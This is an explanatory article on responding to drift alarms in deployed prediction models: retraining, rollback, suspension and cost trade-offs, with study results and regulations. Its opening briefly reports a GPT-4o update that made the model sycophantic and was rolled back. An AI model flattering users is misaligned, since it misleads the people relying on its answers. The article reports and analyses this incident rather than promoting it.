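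OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests and plans to let volunteers try some updates early. It has also committed to stopping a release over behavioural problems, even if the A/B results look good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or testers' judgement.

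## What should an alarm trigger, and what does acting on it cost?

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause and on what would be lost by doing without the model. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o because its own update had caused the problem, but a fund can't undo a change in the market.

| Response | When it suits | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The cause is unclear | The model keeps making mistakes in the meantime |
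| Reduce use | The evidence is weak, or only some cases are affected | Part of the loss continues and part of the benefit disappears |
| Suspend | Failure is likely and mistakes are expensive | A false alarm costs the whole benefit of the model |
| Retrain | Outcomes have changed and enough new labels exist | The new model may be worse |
| Return to an earlier version | A recent update caused the failure | The earlier version may be out of date |

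### Repair or retrain?

A data fault calls for repair. If the parcel shop retrains its model while a faulty feed sends distances in miles instead of kilometres, the new model learns that "10" means a journey of 16 kilometres. It works well until an engineer repairs the feed. Then it treats every 10-kilometre delivery as a 16-kilometre one, and the shop has a second failure. Sadeghian and colleagues regard adapting to corrupted data as a mistake, because the relation the model should learn hasn't changed.

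After a concept shift, the shop has to retrain the model on new data. If the carrier has closed its night shift, for example, deliveries take longer but the distances are still correct, so there is nothing to repair. Restoring an earlier version of the model doesn't help, because it also learned the old delivery times. Before retraining, the shop has to wait for labels from parcels sent after the closure.

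An alarm based on errors can look the same in both cases, so the shop should check the feed before it retrains.

### Retraining, alerts and rollback compared

Sadeghian and colleagues tested a procedure that retrains the model after an alarm only if at least 70% of the cases in the training window have labels and accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the current model.

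A retrained model has to pass a trial in which it handles a fifth of the cases at first and then all of them, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison. The procedure restores the old model (a rollback) if the new one performs clearly worse, if it performs worse than a rule that always gives the most common answer, or if the inputs look corrupted.

This caution takes time. With the study's settings, a full cycle needs about 6,390 cases: 2,690 to collect labels, 2,300 for the limited trial and 1,400 for the full one. At 180 parcels a day, the parcel shop would need about five weeks to handle that many.

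The study compared the procedure with six other policies on 13 data streams, eight real and five with artificial changes. Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for its responses. The penalty was measured in errors, so a retraining penalty of 200 means that one retraining counts as much as 200 wrong predictions. That penalty would fit the parcel shop if a wrong prediction cost $2 and a retraining cost $400.

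When each retraining was penalised as much as one error, one of two simple policies, retraining on a fixed schedule or retraining at every alarm, had or tied for the highest score on every stream. The three-response procedure beat retraining at every alarm on only three of the 13 streams. Removing the trial, and therefore the possibility of a rollback, raised the procedure's score on 11 streams, because the trial had rejected many new models that would have been improvements.

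The procedure did better when each retraining was counted as equal to many errors. On four streams, there was a range of these values within which it beat scheduled retraining, retraining at every alarm and doing nothing. The range was 41 to 1,013 errors per retraining on one stream, and it began at 146, 162 and 237 on the other three. Above the range, doing nothing was better.

### The corruption test

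Sadeghian and colleagues expected rollback to be most useful when retraining had fitted a model to corrupted data. They tested this on airline flight records after changing some of the units and removing some values. The corruption was subtle enough that the procedure's input checks caught only 0.5% of it. The table shows average scores when each retraining counts as much as one error.

| Policy | Original flight data | With subtle corruption |
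|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 289,503 | 291,741 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 324,869 | 324,879 |
| Retrain at every alarm | 330,968 | 327,337 |
| Three-response procedure | 302,233 | 301,518 |

In 22 of 30 runs, the procedure rolled back models after the corruption began, but it scored about 25,800 lower than the policy of retraining at every alarm. Sadeghian and colleagues conclude that the test does not support their hypothesis.

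The procedure was already about 28,700 behind on the original data (first column), so corruption was not the main reason for the gap. Scheduled retraining lost nothing to the corruption, so there was little damage for a rollback to prevent. The corruption also lasted until the end of the data, so a model trained on corrupted inputs had learned from the kind of inputs it would continue to receive.

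The simulation also had no engineer to repair the feed, so each alert added a cost but never led to a fix. The study therefore can't show what investigation is worth, but it does show that a careful procedure can cost more than it saves when retraining is cheap.

After seeing the earlier results, the researchers designed a further test to examine what to do after a rollback. A fixed waiting period stops the system from repeatedly retraining on bad data, but it can also block retraining when a real change follows. The test data contained a period of corruption, then 500 clean cases, then a real change. A fixed wait of 5,000 cases blocked retraining when the change arrived in all 30 runs. A wait that ended once the inputs had been clean for 200 cases never blocked it, and accuracy was 67.0%, compared with 62.5% for the fixed wait. The researchers built the data to produce this situation, so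 the result shows only that the problem can occur.

### Choosing responses within a budget

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, give the operator seven possible responses and assign each a cost:

- no action: 0
- adjusting the model's stated probabilities: 0.2
- handing cases to a person or another fallback: 0.3
- adapting the model to recent inputs without labels: 1
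- returning to an earlier version: 1.5
- retraining: 12
- requesting labels: 0.05 each

The controller, a program that chooses the response, has a limited budget for labels and must wait between retrainings and between rollbacks. It uses input shifts, the model's uncertainty and any available labels to estimate what kind of change has occurred. It also checks a random sample of n recent cases and calculates an upper limit on the model's current error rate:

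U = R̂ + √( ln(π²n² / 6δ) / (2n) )

R̂ is the error rate in the sample, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit U is wrong. If U is within the operator's tolerance, the controller chooses among the less demanding responses. If U exceeds that tolerance, the controller hands cases over and then schedules a rollback or retraining.

For this check, with a tolerance of 20% and δ = 0.05, the operator needs at least 173 labels before U can fall below the tolerance, even if the model gets every labelled case right. The full method needs more because it also corrects for repeated checks.

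The table shows the reported results on medical images from several hospitals. A violation is a time step when the error rate exceeded 20%, and recovery is the number of steps until it fell back below that level.

| Policy | Total cost | Violations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm without action | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Constant adaptation | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
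| Controller without the label check | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Controller with the label check | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

These numbers contradict the paper's definitions. A model that takes 62 steps to recover must have at least 62 violations, but the table reports none. The row for alarms without action has the same problem, with 46 violations and a recovery of 210 steps, and so do the results on the two other datasets. Using a few random labels to decide between minor and drastic responses is sensible, but these results are weak evidence of how well it works.

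### What the stock ranker's gate cost

A gate that suspends a trading model gives up the profits the model would have made. To compare policies, *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* uses the Sharpe ratio. For monthly returns with average μ and standard deviation σ, it calculates the yearly figure as

Sharpe ratio = (μ / σ) × √12

An average of 2% a month with a standard deviation of 4% gives about 1.73.

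Sanderink's chosen policy combines three rules. The gate stops all trading when the model's recent realised performance is poor. On other days, the policy holds smaller positions in volatile stocks, and it cuts positions by 30% in the stocks whose rankings a second model scores as least reliable.

| Policy | Sharpe ratio, whole record | Sharpe ratio, five months of holdout | Worst loss, March–July 2024 |
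|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal positions | 2.73 | 1.65 | 7.4% |
| Gate, equal positions | 1.93 | −0.32 | 7.4% |
| No gate, smaller volatile positions | 2.61 | 1.60 | 8.8% |
| Gate, smaller volatile positions | 1.89 | 0.38 | 8.4% |
| Chosen policy, with all three rules | 1.88 | 0.93 | 6.7% |

The chosen policy was idle on 47% of days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.88, compared with 2.73 without the gate, and the worst loss in the 2024 crisis fell only from 7.4% to 6.7%. With equal positions, adding the gate left the worst loss at 7.4%, so even that small improvement didn't come from the gate alone.

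A random switch makes a useful comparison. Suppose an operator traded in a randomly chosen 53% of months and earned nothing in the others. If the ungated monthly Sharpe ratio is s = 2.73/√12 ≈ 0.79 and p is the share of active months, the expected yearly figure is roughly

√12 × s√p / √(1 + (1 − p)s²) ≈ 1.74

The gate with equal positions had a Sharpe ratio of 1.93. With 90 months of returns, a ratio of this size has a standard error of about 0.4, so the gate did not clearly beat random switching. This calculation assumes that the gate's share of idle months is similar to its share of idle days.

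The gate did poorly on returns partly because it tracks rank correlation, which fell in 2024 while the simulated profits continued. Profit depends on how far the 20 stocks in the portfolio move, not on the order of all the stocks. Returns also differed more between stocks that year, so a few correct choices could earn a lot. Sanderink reports a best month of +64% for the ungated portfolio, which was about 40% of the sum of its 14 monthly returns in the holdout. Much of the profit could therefore have come from one lucky month, so it doesn't show that the ranker was still reliable.

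Sanderink also tried reducing positions gradually as the gate's score fell, instead of switching off. This cut the worst crisis loss by roughly 60%, but the Sharpe ratio in the holdout was −0.34, against 0.93 for the chosen on/off policy. Halving every position all the time would leave the Sharpe ratio unchanged, because it halves both return and volatility. Gradual scaling lowers the ratio if positions are small in the good months, and Sanderink attributes the result to the slow signal keeping positions small during the recovery.

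That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The holdout figures cover only five complete months, and a Sharpe ratio from five months has a standard error of about 1.5. The on/off gate with equal positions scored −0.32, almost the same as gradual scaling, so the chosen policy's advantage may come from its position sizes rather than from switching off completely.

### The tariff episode of April 2026

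Several alarms and responses can overlap, as in Sanderink's live monitoring system, which traded only on paper. The population stability index (PSI), the measure of input shift described earlier, has a critical level of 0.50.

| Date | Signal or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | PSI of 1.93 for volatility and 1.85 for trading volume | Review of the model |
| 30 March | Average rank correlation of about −0.145 for the quarter | New model version |
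| 2 April | Broad tariff announcement | None |
| 6 April | Gate score of 0.330; that week's rankings later score −0.604 | No gate alert |
| 7 April | Concern about the new tariffs | Another new version |
| 13 April | Gate score down to 0.247; PSI of 0.645 | Positions cut to about 15% of normal size |
| 20 April | Second week with a gate score below 0.30 | Gate alert |

The input monitor gave a warning almost three weeks before the announcement, though the warning couldn't have been a response to the tariffs. The realised signal fell only after the bad week's outcomes had arrived. A separate rule, which required both a critical PSI and a poor recent record, cut positions a week before the gate's own alert. Only one of the previous four weeks had been positive.

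The new version of 7 April came too early to learn from the change, because a 20-day forecast made after the announcement would not have a label until about the start of May. Sanderink's log also records a version that lasted from 6 to 7 April. A software bug that retraining would not have fixed had left two of its inputs empty, and a test alongside the existing system showed that the new version's rankings had reversed.

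From 30 March to 20 April the paper portfolio lost 13.7%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 12.1%. These results cover only 15 days and come from unreliable trading records, and Sanderink excludes them from the evidence on performance. They can't show how much the smaller positions saved.

### When is suspension worth it?

Let p be the probability that the model is failing, given the alarm. A working model gains G a day compared with the fallback, which is whatever the operator would use instead, and a failing one loses L a day. Suspending is worth it on average if

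p × L > (1 − p) × G, or equivalently p > G / (G + L)

Suppose a working model earns $10,000 a day more than the fallback, and a failing one earns $30,000 a day less. The operator should then suspend the model if the probability that it is failing is above 25%.

In the first section's example, 20 of the gate's 65 warnings were correct in the year with 25 failing days, so p is about 31% and suspending the model is worthwhile. In the year with five failing days, 4 of 53 warnings were correct, so p is below 8% and the operator should investigate but keep the model running.

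Closing and reopening positions also costs money. If a suspension lasts d days and switching costs K in total, the rule becomes

d × [p × L − (1 − p) × G] > K

With p at 31%, suspension saves about $2,300 a day. Over ten days that is $23,000, enough to cover switching costs of $15,000 but not $30,000. This calculation assumes a failing model would keep failing for all ten days.

For Sanderink's ranker, just under half the days on which the gate was closed were bad, judged on predictions made a month earlier. For predictions made the same day, the gate is barely better than guessing, so p, the probability that a day is bad when the gate is closed, is probably close to the overall share of bad days, 34%. Suspension would then make sense only if a bad day lost more than about twice what a good day earns.

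The fallback's accuracy matters as much as the probability. In the parcel shop's stormy week, the model's error rate rose to 12%, but replacing it with the rule "always say on time" would have made the predictions worse, because that rule was wrong 20% of the time.

A similar calculation works for retraining. One of the policies that Sadeghian and colleagues tested retrains only if

Δ × H ≥ ρ

where Δ is the drop in accuracy, H the expected number of predictions before the next change, and ρ the retraining price in errors. If the parcel shop expects 16,200 parcels before the next change, a drop of four percentage points would cost 648 errors, so retraining is worth a price of 200. A drop of one point would cost only 162, so it is not. The rule is optimistic because it assumes that retraining recovers all the lost accuracy. At prices of one and ten errors, it still beat the three-response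 procedure on ten of the 13 streams.

### Keeping a suspended model running

A suspended model should keep making predictions that nobody acts on. Otherwise no new labels arrive for its predictions, and a monitor of realised performance can't show a recovery. An operator would then have to restart the model without evidence that it works again or leave it off permanently.

Suppose the stock ranker's average rank correlation recovers from −0.02 to 0.07, and its weighted average starts at −0.02. With a half-life of 30 trading days, the expected average after n new scores is

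0.07 − 0.09 × 2^(−n/30)

It rises above zero after 11 scores, or about 31 trading days including the 20-day wait for the first label. If the operator waits for it to reach 0.04, to avoid switching on and off repeatedly, it takes about 68 trading days. The gate therefore both closes and reopens late.

A fund can test a stock model's predictions without trading on them, because it sees the returns either way. In a hospital, testing a model with its alerts hidden can be fairer than testing it in normal use, because doctors can't respond to the alerts by preventing the outcomes they predict. A lender learns less from unused predictions, because it still can't see whether applicants who receive no loan would have repaid one.

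Before restarting a model, the operator should also know why it recovered. If an engineer repaired a faulty feed, a short check on correct inputs may be enough. If the market changed and then changed back, only new outcomes can show that the model works again.

### What current rules require

The US bank guidance of April 2026 replaced SR 11-7, the main American guidance on model risk since 2011. The new guidance is not binding and leaves thresholds and responses to each bank. The Basel rules for value-at-risk models are unusual because they fix the consequence of an alarm. Too many breaches raise a bank's capital requirement.

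Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which include those used to assess people's creditworthiness, to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

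These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not the devices use AI. The FDA has no general rule requiring continuous performance monitoring for every AI device. It recommended monitoring plans in draft guidance in January 2025, and in September 2025 it asked for public comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in practice.

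The FDA also lets manufacturers seek approval for planned changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can retrain a model within its limits without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one, which would lengthen the time between an alarm and a remedy.
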